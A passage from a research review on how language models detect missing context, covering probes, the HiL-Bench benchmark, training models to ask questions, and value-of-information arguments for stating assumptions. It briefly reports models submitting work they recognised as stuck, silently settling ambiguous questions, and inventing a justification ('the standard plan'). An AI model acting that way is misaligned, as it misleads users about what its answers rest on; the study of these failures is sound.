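It is less clear what the state represents. The formula gives a candidate direction for every layer and several positions in the prompt, and Lavi and colleagues chose the one that most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable". That direction may simply make the model give that reply. In favour of their interpretation, it also sorted new questions by answerability, and its recall fell by only 7.4% on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 30.2% for an ordinary probe. But the prompt had already invited the models to abstain, and the activations came from just before the reply, so a direction that tracked how likely the model was to abstain would also sort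 the questions.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, found that altering a few neurons can make a model abstain from answering ambiguous questions. They used questions that Llama 3.1 8B had always answered. After they altered three of its neurons, the model abstained on 52% of those from AmbigQA. Altering one neuron in each of two other models had a smaller effect, with abstention rates of 18% and 13%.

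Their probes separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91% to 95% accuracy on AmbigQA, far above the balanced accuracy of the models that Su and Cardie questioned directly. But the probes may have partly detected length, because the clear questions in this test are rewrites of the ambiguous ones with details added and tend to be longer. The gap may therefore overstate how much ambiguity models detect without reporting it. As a partial check, Zhang and colleagues applied smaller probes, which read only those few neurons, to 1,000 ordinary trivia questions. These probes classified 89% to 99% of the questions as clear, but trivia questions are usually quite detailed too.

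Even when a probe can accurately read information from a model's internal state, that information may not guide the model's answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a medical study, tested whether Qwen 2.5 7B could recognize dangerous situations in cases written by physicians. A probe separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model's written replies identified only 45% of the dangers. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points, which isn't meaningful because an AUROC is not a detection rate, but the replies clearly left out much of what the probe could read. The study is only an analogy here, because it tested whether the model recognized danger, not whether it noticed missing facts.

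### Acting on the signal from outside

If a model doesn't act on the signal, the software running it could. Liu and colleagues ran their probe while the models reasoned. When the probe indicated that a problem was unanswerable, they inserted an instruction to stop and reply "I don't know" if anything was undefined or missing. Correct abstention on the main test set rose from 17–54% to 61–78%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. On this set, triggering the instruction with the probe worked better than interrupting the model to see whether it would already say "I don't know".

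Kamiński and colleagues had less success with a similar gate on single questions. They used probes trained on other kinds of gap, and replaced the model's answer with an abstention when the probe's score was high enough. The models behaved correctly on 52% to 61% of questions with the gate, up from 32% to 43% without it. But adding one line to the prompt inviting the models to abstain worked better, with 58% to 66% correct. The gate's main fault was its threshold. In two models, the gate fired on at least 94% of the mathematics problems and on none of the questions from one passage dataset, although the probe's scores usually ranked questions within each dataset better than chance.

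In conversations with a simulated user, the gate made the model ask a question whenever the probe indicated that something was missing. In one task, the model must work out how much Maria raises from a muffin sale. The user first gives the number of trays, and the gate prompts the model to ask how many muffins each holds and then what they cost. The gate fails to fire at the next message, so the model multiplies 72 muffins by $2 and answers $144. The user mentions only afterward that Maria is donating a quarter of the muffins, and the model corrects its answer to $108.

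The table shows the share of conversations that ended with a correct result. Before the model gives its final answer, the recap prompt restates everything the user has said.

| Model | No gate | Probe gate | Gate given the true labels | Recap prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76% | 69% | 72% | 84% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 60% | 68% | 68% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 51% | 58% | 66% | 63% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 81% | 85% | 86% | 86% |

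The probe gate was significantly better than no gate for Granite and Gemma, significantly worse for Qwen, and no different for Ministral. Between 74% and 88% of the questions it triggered came when something was missing, compared with 54% to 58% for a gate that fired equally often at random times. The random gate also led to far fewer correct results.

The column for true labels is the most informative, because that gate always used the correct answer to whether the user had supplied enough. It did at most 8 percentage points better than the probe gate, and for Qwen it was still worse than no gate, so perfect detection would have added little in these conversations. The models often answered too early without lasting harm, as with the muffins, because they revised the answer when the remaining facts arrived. Their poor use of the replies to their questions limited them more, and a better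 signal of missing context would not fix that.

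## The view that asking can be trained

A test that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to ask how heavy a parcel is. If that is why models don't ask, rewarding good questions should change their behaviour. In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) call the failure to ask "a training problem, not a capability problem". They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, and their benchmark provides the most detailed evidence for this view. They trained one model to ask better questions, and the top score on the benchmark has since risen to about 80%, though the cause of that rise is much less clear.

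### How HiL-Bench works

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 300 tasks. Half require an agent to change the code of a large software project, and half require it to answer a question by writing a query in SQL, the standard database language. According to the paper, annotators took tasks that strong models could already solve and put three to five gaps in each, for a total of 1,131 gaps.

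Only 42% of the gaps involve missing information. One database question, for example, mentions "quick pit stops" without giving a time limit. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for countries in the Middle East that doesn't specify which countries count. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

Each gap had to meet seven criteria. It must be realistic, and it must arise from the task itself, so that a reasonable engineer would think of it. Leaving it open must make the result wrong. It must have a single exact resolution that the agent can't guess, find by trying many values, or read in anything it can see. Resolving one gap must not reveal another.

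Elfeki and colleagues also ran each task in two ways before accepting it. Reference models had to solve it no more than 5% of the time when they couldn't ask questions, and at least one had to come close to 90% when every gap was filled. These checks remove the lucky guesses that make other tests hard to score, but they make the benchmark stricter than ordinary work. Annotators rejected any gap that a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection, would fill, so a sensible assumption almost never succeeds.

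The agent can ask questions of a simulated human, a language model (Llama 3.3 70B) with a list of the gaps and their resolutions. If a question targets a gap on the list, the agent gets the exact resolution. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers several gaps gets at most one answer.

The simulated human is fairly accurate, with 97% precision and 91% recall compared with human labels, so it rejected about one good question in eleven. If these errors were independent, an agent that asked one good question about each of four gaps would get all four answers only about 69% of the time ($0.91^4$), though the agent could rephrase and try again.

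Ask-F1 scores the questions. Let $Q$ be the questions an agent asks, $Q_{\text{rel}}$ those that target a gap, $B$ the gaps in the task, and $B_{\text{addr}}$ the gaps that its questions resolve:

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{|Q_{\text{rel}}|}{|Q|},\qquad \text{Recall}=\frac{|B_{\text{addr}}|}{|B|},\qquad \text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\cdot\text{Precision}\cdot\text{Recall}}{\text{Precision}+\text{Recall}}.$$

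Ask-F1 penalizes irrelevant questions, which is why the agent that asked fifty questions scored only 14.5% despite its 80% recall. But every task it is scored on has gaps, so Ask-F1 doesn't measure whether an agent would avoid asking questions when a task is complete.

### What models did in spring 2026

The figures below come from *HiL Bench*, the copy of the paper on Scale's website. Each agent had three attempts at a task, and the task counts as solved if any attempt succeeded (pass@3). "Full information" means the agent received every resolution at the start. "Can ask" means it had to decide for itself whether to ask.

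| Model | Solved, full information | Solved, can ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |
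| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |

The drop in solved tasks is dramatic, but it exaggerates how many gaps the models missed, because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. Suppose it resolves each of four gaps with probability $r$, independently, and makes no other mistakes. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is

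$$1-(1-r^4)^3.$$

This is 34% for $r=0.6$ and 79% for $r=0.8$. The formula is crude. On the database tasks, it is close to the actual results for Gemini and Claude but gives less than 1% for GPT-5.4, which solved 17%. This is presumably because GPT-5.4 resolved every gap in some tasks and few in others. Still, the formula shows that a moderate change in recall can greatly change the number of solved tasks.

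The models failed for different reasons. The GPT models asked between one and two questions per task, fewer than half the number of gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 asked an average of 4.7 questions on software tasks, which had an average of 3.6 gaps, but it found only about a third of the gaps because it often asked about the wrong things. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that gaps in software tasks are harder to recognize because models know so many common engineering patterns and fall back on them when a project needs something else.

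Most of the gaps are not apparent from the request. When Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of each database task and the ability to ask questions, with no access to the database or its documentation, its recall fell from just over 60% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, which often appear in the description itself. An agent might discover that "overcrowded" has no definition only after looking for one in the database. A model trained to question the user before it starts work would therefore miss most of these gaps.

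The paper also reports an often-repeated finding that in 45% of Claude's "alignment" failures, a category that includes pursuing the wrong goal and making things up, Claude recognized that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. This is weaker support than it may seem for the view that models notice gaps but answer regardless, because the figure covers only 20 failures, from the condition in which Claude had no way to ask. When Claude could ask, the figure was 40%, again out of 20. Those eight cases show that this does happen, but they are a small part of Claude's failures overall.

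### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model from 2025, on 120 tasks in one domain. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated one it had already resolved. At the end of each task, it received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about.

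This reward strongly favours asking. In a task with four gaps, the first good question about a gap is worth $0.3+0.25=0.55$. If $p$ is the chance that a question hits a new gap, asking pays whenever

$$0.55\,p>0.1\,(1-p),\quad\text{that is, whenever } p>0.15.$$

A model gains reward on average even if only one question in six is on target. Solving the task earns no reward, which suggests that any increase in solved tasks comes from the answers the model gets to its questions.

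The table shows results on 30 tasks per domain that the model had not trained on.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on the other domain | Trained on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1, database | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Ask-F1, software | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Solved, database | 11% | – | 24% |
| Solved, software | 1% | – | 7% |

Training clearly improved the questions, raising both precision and recall. Its effect on the number of tasks solved is less certain, because with 30 test tasks the gains were about four more database tasks and two more software tasks.

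Elfeki and colleagues put most weight on transfer between domains. A model trained only on database tasks improved nearly half as much on software questions as one trained on software, and the reverse was roughly true. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than rules of thumb about databases or code.

That may be right, but there is a simpler explanation. The two domains have the same simulated human, reward and number of gaps per task. A model could learn in one domain that tasks always have gaps and that asking is rewarded, then apply this in the other. On software tasks the untrained model had an Ask-F1 of only 4%, so even a general habit of asking specific questions would have improved its score. To tell the explanations apart, the researchers would need to give the trained model complete tasks and see whether it stopped asking.

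### What instructions can do without training

Prompting can produce some of the improvement that training does. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) tested several commercial coding agents on the same benchmark. Each agent combines a model with a harness, the software that supplies the model's context and tools and runs its actions. For example, Codex ran GPT-5.5, and Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.7.

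With their default settings, Codex solved 7% of tasks and Claude Code 3%. The agents rarely asked questions, partly because some harnesses discourage or block them once the agent moves from planning to writing code. The information missing from HiL-Bench tasks often becomes apparent only then.

The researchers then added detailed instructions on when and how to ask, repeated them in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request), and gave the agents a new tool for asking. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. The models' weights had not changed, so GPT-5.5 must already have been able to find many more gaps than it asked about by default.

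The same wording didn't work equally well for both agents. When Codex was bluntly warned that it would fail unless it asked questions, and was also told not to infer answers from existing code, its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Under the same instructions, Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions and solved 12% of tasks. It benefited more from the rule against inference, which improved its results by 22%, because it had been finding hints in the code and using them to justify not asking. That rule alone made little difference to Codex.

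These instructions would be a nuisance in most real projects, because an agent that may not rely on "implicit answers" in the code will ask about many things it could have worked out. In HiL-Bench the answer is never in the code, so the rule doesn't lead to unnecessary questions.

### The ranking in December 2026

Scale's current ranking is very different from the spring results. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3, Grok 4.7 with 76.0 and Muse Ember 1.0 with 74.0. The margins of error are more than 4 points, so the order of the top four could easily be different. GPT 6.1 Terra has 68.0, and Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks of the four models first tested, has 38.3.

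These numbers are pass@3 scores, not Ask-F1. Most of them correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300 (79.67% is 239 tasks), and their margins of error match a standard formula for a proportion from a sample of 300. GPT-5.4's score of 9.7 is also close to its spring pass@3 of 9% and far from its Ask-F1 of 34%.

The commentary Trinh and colleagues publish with the ranking still describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, at 24%. This comparison with the paper's spring results shows that the ranking and the commentary disagree even about the old models.

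| Model | Recall, spring | Pass@3, spring | Pass@3, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 29% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 27% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 24% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 20% | 35.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29% | 15% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 9% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 18% | 4% | 4.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 12% | 7% | 6.3% |

Scale has evidently rerun or rescored these models, without explaining why. The four that found about half the gaps in spring gained 11 to 15 points, while the scores of the four that found fewer than a third barely changed. A simulated human that accepted more phrasings would have this effect, because it would help only agents that ask. A change in the tasks or in the number of steps an agent may take might also have it. Whatever the cause, the fair comparison for today's 80% or so is about 40% for the best spring models, not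 24%.

That is still a large improvement, corresponding by the rough formula above to an increase in recall from about 62% to 80%. Muse Wonder now solves about as many tasks by asking as Claude Opus 4.6 solved in spring with full information. Newer models would presumably solve more with full information than Opus 4.6 did, but the ranking doesn't include that condition, so we can't tell how much of the gap remains.

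Better noticing of missing context must be part of the explanation, because each gap needs a specific question and an agent can't solve these tasks with a vague request for more details. But pass@3 doesn't penalize unnecessary questions, so an agent could score well by asking about every unspecified detail, which would annoy any real user. Ask-F1 scores would reveal this, but the ranking doesn't include them.

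Greater readiness to ask could also explain a great deal. HiL-Dynamics raised Codex from 7% to 53% without changing the model, a bigger gain than the one from Opus 4.6 to Muse Wonder. The agents in the ranking are also primed to ask, because the system prompt tells them that a knowledgeable human is available and that they should use the tool for anything they can't resolve themselves. The agents in HiL-Dynamics rarely asked with their default settings. Every model in *DelegationBench* (2026) also stopped to ask less often when it was acting than when it was judging what to do. A model could therefore score 80% on HiL-Bench and still rarely ask in ordinary use.

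Developers may also have trained their models on similar tasks. Scale has published 200 of the 300 tasks and a reward that works for training, and Qwen3 32B improved after training on only 120 tasks. Developers could benefit without training on the benchmark's answers, because similar tasks would teach the same habits. The models' ranking gives some support for this, because it doesn't follow general capability very closely. DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 47.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 38.5, although their names suggest that Pro is the more capable model.

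There may also be a conflict of interest. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, according to *Life After Llama*, and two of the top four models are Meta's. This isn't evidence that Meta had special access to the tasks, and models from Anthropic and xAI have nearly the same scores. Separate results for the 100 private tasks would help settle the matter. If a model did much worse on those than on the public ones, the likely reason would be that it had trained on the published tasks.

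### Other ways to train questions

Earlier work on training models to ask questions mostly focused on conversation. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes one method that simulates how a conversation would continue after each possible question, then trains the model to prefer questions that lead to a correct final answer. A question that doesn't change the result earns no credit.

In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reward a model directly for the questions it asks. They used professional writing tasks from 25 fields, such as planning a term of mathematics lessons, and hid the recommended procedure and the required format from the model. The model could ask a simulated user up to five questions. A question earned 1 point if the simulated user would need at least one sentence of the hidden material to answer it, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o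 then wrote the final text from the conversation.

Reinforcement learning raised the average score for the finished text from 0.50 to 0.65 for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations, lowered that model's score from 0.50 to 0.46. GPT-4o's score also fell after supervised fine-tuning, from 0.51 to 0.47. Copying invented examples of good questions apparently didn't teach either model which questions would be useful in a new task.

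The trained model's questions are odd, though. For the mathematics lessons, it asked how to create a flexible plan that adapts to students' engagement. A teacher might well ask the model that, and would have little use for being asked it in return. The question earned a reward because the simulated user had the hidden procedure and could recite it. Human judges preferred the trained model's questions to o3-mini's by 62% to 20%, but they were told to favour questions that would inspire a brainstorming session, and such questions don't necessarily obtain a missing fact.

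In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that only asks questions. They rewarded questions about information that affects whether the task succeeds and that a user can realistically provide, having first estimated both properties from software tasks. With this model's questions, an agent resolved as many underspecified software issues as it did with GPT-5's, using 41% fewer questions.

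Another approach uses a checklist of the information the researchers removed. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), a judge model records which items on the list each question covers and turns this into rewards during the conversation. The training also includes users who state something false, so that the model learns to correct them as well as to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model with GPT-4o playing a user who knows exactly what they want. Real users are often less sure, so a model trained only with ideal ones may learn to expect better answers than it will get.

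### Does training make models ask too much?

One 2026 study found that some training methods can make models ask too few questions, even though rewarding questions would be expected to make them ask too many. The evidence from that year is limited.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trains models to work out which of several objects a speaker means. The best policy asked questions in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, and it asked the right number in 98% of cases. This is impressive, but the task makes it easy to know when to stop, because the model should keep asking only while more than one candidate remains. A model that is missing context seldom has a list of candidates to narrow down.

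Even on this task, reinforcement learning sometimes taught models to stop asking questions too soon. In one training run with GRPO, which compares each response with its group's average, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. A model trained with another method, ArCHer, asked the right number of questions in only 34% of the cases that needed three, compared with 67% for the supervised model.

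Training can also reduce the number of tokens an assistant uses when clarifying a task. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* reports a study with human participants in which the trained assistant used an average of 2,698 tokens, compared with 5,563 for the untrained version, and produced results closer to the study's reference. The difference remained between conversations with the same number of answers, which suggests that the trained assistant reasoned less as well as asking less.

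## The view that a stated assumption is often better than a question

On this view, users are often no better off when a model asks more questions, so training it to do so may not be worthwhile. Almost every request leaves something out, but most of the gaps are harmless, and each question takes up the user's time. A model that replies "Assuming it weighs under 2 kg, 6 euros" gives most customers the right price at once, and the others can correct the assumption.

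Ordinary requests can leave several choices open. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) examined code generated for 180 short programming tasks, with an average of about 11 lines per task. Every task involved at least two choices that the request had not settled, and the average was 3.8. For example, GPT-4o wrote seven lines of code to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The code returns the numbers' positions rather than the numbers, stops at the first pair, returns an empty list if there is no pair, and uses extra memory to run faster. Answering questions about all four choices first could take a programmer as much effort as writing the seven lines.

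Wu didn't measure how many of these choices would have bothered a user. That would require running agents without the missing facts to see which tasks still succeed. Some choices clearly matter, as in another of his examples, where code for a login system protects passwords with MD5, an outdated method. The code works, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem.

Developers have adopted a version of this view. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The model should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to cover a different Rochester. Asking which one the user means counts as a violation. But the model should ask a question when a user requests help with a Valentine's card to a husband, because a generic card would be of little use. More recently, OpenAI's *Using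 GPT-6.2* suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them.

### What a question is worth

In decision theory, a question is worth asking if the value of the information exceeds the cost of getting it. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) credits Howard's work of the 1960s with the idea that this value is the most a decision maker would pay to have the information before acting. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this to a model deciding whether to question its user.

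Let $\theta$ be what the user left out, $b(\theta)$ the probability the model gives to each possibility, and $U(\theta,a)$ how good response $a$ would be. The best the model can expect without asking is

$$V(b)=\max_a\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

If the user gives answer $y$ to question $q$, the model's probabilities change to $b_y$. The question's value is the average improvement over the possible answers, and the model should ask if this exceeds the question's cost $c$:

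$$\text{VoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q)\,V(b_y)-V(b)>c.$$

In the parcel example, the best guess is 6 euros, which is wrong 30% of the time. Suppose a wrong price costs the customer 10 euros and answering a question takes attention worth 1 euro. Asking for the weight removes an expected loss of $0.3\times10=3$ euros, so it is worthwhile. If a wrong price costs only 2 euros, asking saves an expected 0.6 euros and is not worthwhile. Asking breaks even when a wrong price costs about 3.33 euros.

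The model's uncertainty is the same in both cases, so Chow's confidence threshold would have to be 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

The value of asking also depends on the question. When errors cost 10 euros, asking "Is it over 2 kg?" would save 2 euros instead of 3, because after a "yes" the model would answer 9 euros and still be wrong a third of the time. Asking about the colour of the wrapping would save nothing, even if the model were very unsure about it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make this objection, in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, to methods that choose whichever question reduces uncertainty most.

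Researchers can calculate the exact value of a hidden fact in some artificial tasks, but a model handling a real request has to estimate it.

### What stating the assumption adds

The calculation so far compares asking with answering silently. Stating the assumption is a third option, and its cost depends on whether the user catches a wrong assumption. Let $p$ be the chance that the assumption is wrong, $d$ the chance that the user notices in time if it is, $k$ the cost of correcting it, and $L$ the cost of an uncorrected error. Ignoring the moment it takes to read the extra words, the expected cost is

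$$p\,\big[d\,k+(1-d)\,L\big].$$

The table uses $p=0.3$ and a cost of 1 euro for each question or correction. It assumes that users catch 90% of wrong assumptions that are stated in time to be corrected, and none that are left unstated.

| Situation | Answer silently | State the assumption | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error costs 2 euros | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| An error costs 10 euros | 3.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
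| An error costs 10 euros and nobody can undo it | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Stating the assumption is better in the first two rows because it bothers only the customers whose parcels are heavier than assumed, whereas a question bothers everyone. But this depends on users noticing when the assumption is wrong. When an error costs 10 euros, stating the assumption is better than asking only if users catch at least 74% of wrong assumptions.

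Irreversible actions strengthen the case for asking in two ways. Suppose an agent assumes a parcel is light, buys a non-refundable label, and sends the parcel before the user reads the message. Stating the assumption doesn't help, because the user can no longer correct it. The error may also cost much more. If the parcel comes back and the user misses a deadline worth 50 euros, a question that costs 1 euro is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 2%. OpenAI gives the example of a text meant for a user's spouse that goes to an ex. In its GPT-6.2 guidance, OpenAI instructs the model to stop and ask before irreversible or destructive actions.

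How much a question disrupts the work also varies. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the effect of an interruption depends on when it comes. The GPT-6.2 guidance describes a tool that lets the model ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. Asking is then less disruptive, so a model with such a tool should ask somewhat more often.

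### How well the rule works with simulated users

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games in which each question reduced the score by 0.05 points. Identifying an animal earned 1 point and identifying a patient's disease earned 10. In one of their examples, the model kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it. Across all their tasks, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

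The exceptions matter for this view because they include cases where the model should not have asked. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.20 per question, the rule scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. The model apparently overestimated how much its questions would help.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also consider that users may correct a wrong answer without being asked. Their method, REVOIR, generates several things the user might want, simulates the replies to a question and the corrections to an answer, and then asks or answers, depending on which has the higher expected value. When a simulated user could correct wrong answers in one experiment with a small Llama model, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more.

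They also tested REVOIR on cooking tasks where the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions asked about five times as many as REVOIR but satisfied 44%. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than a model that always asked, so asking more did not guarantee a better result.

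However, the simulated user in the question-answering test is supposed to correct every answer that misses the intended meaning. This makes $d$ in the formula above close to 1, the most favourable condition for acting first.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied real users and found that asking questions has a drawback these calculations leave out. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation, and half saw it immediately. Two-thirds of the recommendations broke one of the requirements displayed beside the chat, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the limit was one.

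People who had answered questions felt better understood, but they checked less. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision they had been asked about (60%, compared with 43% for mistakes elsewhere). Being asked about installation seems to have reassured them that the assistant had got it right.

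This adds to the downside of asking a question, but it doesn't show that a stated assumption would be better, because no group received one. The study also gives some reason to doubt that users will catch wrong assumptions. Even among people who weren't asked anything, only 38% of the faulty responses led to a request that correctly named the mistake, far below the 74% in the parcel example. Nobody had labelled those mistakes, though, and a stated assumption such as "assuming installation within two weeks" would be much easier to spot than the same detail in a 200-word plan.

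### The mutual fund studies

In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) tested models on Indian mutual funds, where a true figure can easily mislead. Investors can buy a fund through a Direct plan or a Regular plan, which hold the same portfolio, but the Regular plan's fees include a distributor's commission. Over the same three years, HDFC Flexi Cap Fund returned 14.72% a year to Direct investors and 13.97% to Regular ones, a difference of about 29,300 rupees on an investment of 1 million rupees. A user who asks for "the returns" hasn't specified which figure applies.

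They propose that an assistant should respond in this order:

1. If it knows the investor's plan and other relevant details, answer for those.
2. Otherwise, state the basis of the answer and name the alternatives that matter. If the plan is unknown, give both figures with labels.
3. Ask only if there is no basis for an answer.
4. Decline if the data can't answer the question.

This order is sensible for a question about past returns, where a second figure adds only one line. As a general order, though, it doesn't account for stakes, so it would delay asking even when the user is about to make an irreversible sale. Listing alternatives also becomes impractical as gaps accumulate, since five unknown yes-or-no facts could require 32 different answers.

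The first of their three studies gave models a single figure with a vague label. For example, GPT-4.1 was asked for the net inflow into a category of funds and given a record with a field called "growth". It reported that field's value, 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million). That figure was the change in the funds' total assets, which also reflects market movements. The actual inflow was 29,329 crore. Across 14 such questions in three wordings, three models gave 96 wrong answers out of 126. When they received every candidate figure with a clear label, they gave 7 wrong answers out of 126.

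The labelled data also included the figure the user wanted, so clear labels weren't the only difference. To separate the two effects, Yadav and colleagues gave three small models only the wrong figure, under an accurate name. When that figure belonged to something plainly different, such as another company, the number of answers that presented it as the requested figure fell from 42 to 10 of 54. The number barely changed, from 59 to 57 of 72, when the figure was closely related to the requested measure.

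The three main models were mostly older, but four of the five other models did no better, each giving 99 to 113 wrong answers. The fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave 38 wrong answers and flagged the problem or asked a question in 88 cases.

In the second study, eleven current models received the returns for both plans, clearly labelled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol named the open choice in every answer included in the scoring. This slightly overstates their performance, because the same two models extracted the data for scoring and the researchers left out answers on which the two models disagreed. Five of the other models produced 140 of the 149 answers that settled an open choice without saying so.

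The order of the table's columns affected which plan the model presented first. In 130 of the 145 answers that showed both plans, the model led with the one in the first column, and swapping the columns reversed the order in 61 of 84 matched pairs. This is harmless if people read both figures, but the study didn't test whether they do. A stated assumption can also come with an invented justification. Grok 4.7 called Regular "the standard plan" in 8 of 10 answers when that plan came first in the table, and never when it came second.

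In the third study, an agent had to work out what an investor would receive from selling fund units, which depended on whether the investor lived in India or had already made other gains that year. The agent could look up these facts with a tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 often left out the deciding fact or applied an outdated tax rule. One omission overstated the payment to a non-resident by 16,484 rupees, or about 190 dollars. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the fact without being told to and were right in all 20 runs.

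A model that can look up a recorded fact may not notice when the fact is missing. When Yadav and colleagues removed the investor's residency from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that the residency was missing. They report no such test for the two newest models, so it is unclear whether those would have stated an assumption, asked or guessed.

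The authors warn that their studies show how these failures arise, not how often. They chose the two main agents in the third study because those agents had failed before, and each of the 14 questions in the first study came with a figure that answered a different question. The 96 errors in 126 answers therefore can't be read as an error rate for real customers.

They also tried a prompt that made one small model, gpt-oss-20b, compare the question with what each data field measures before answering. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 of 53, but questions to the user rose from 1 to 33. Even with fully labelled data, where no question was necessary, the model asked in 21 of 53 cases. They calculate that the prompt is the best policy only if an unnecessary question is between half as bad and about as bad as a wrong answer. If a question is less bad than that, always asking is better, and if it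 is worse, using the model without the prompt is better.

### Stated assumptions and silent defaults

"Assuming it weighs under 2 kg, 6 euros" and "It costs 6 euros" contain the same guess, but only the first requires the model to register in some way that the price depends on the weight and that the weight is missing. The case for not asking therefore supports stating the assumption, and it justifies leaving the assumption unstated only where the missing information doesn't matter.

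A stated assumption is evidence of noticing only if it names the right fact and the model drops it once the user supplies that fact. A model that adds "assuming a standard parcel" to every price does so out of habit, like one that always asks for the weight. Writing down a value isn't enough either. In the runs without residency data, Gemini 3.1 Pro entered "resident" in a form whenever it had read the profile, but it never told the user this was a guess.

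Silent defaults are also difficult for others to detect. Yadav and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the data and an explanation of each field, then asked it to judge answers from the first study. It identified 40 of 44 figures with false labels. But it passed 42 of 52 answers that had silently chosen one interpretation of a vague question, since each was true under that interpretation.

A benchmark that gives credit only for questions counts a well-chosen stated assumption as a failure. Wen and colleagues avoided this with their separate category for research agents that assume. HiL-Bench can't test whether a stated assumption is often better than a question, because its designers rejected gaps that a common default would fill.

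The main limit of this view is that a model can state only the assumptions it is aware of making. Wu asked several models to list the unstated choices in a piece of code. The best combination of open models had an F1 score of 0.66 when a match had to identify the same decision as the reference list. These were older models, and GPT-4o had written the reference list, which people checked for only 30 of the 180 tasks. Still, the models missed many assumptions even though they were given the finished code and explicitly told to look for them. A user who sees three stated assumptions may reasonably think there were no others, even if the model also made an important one that it didn't state, such as how to store passwords.

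## Whether models can tell which missing facts matter

To state the right assumption or ask the right question, a model has to connect the missing fact to the result. It might do this by working backward through the task, for example from the cost of posting a parcel to the parcel's weight. Or it might only detect that something is missing, without identifying what. A probe that separates incomplete requests from complete ones could succeed in either case.

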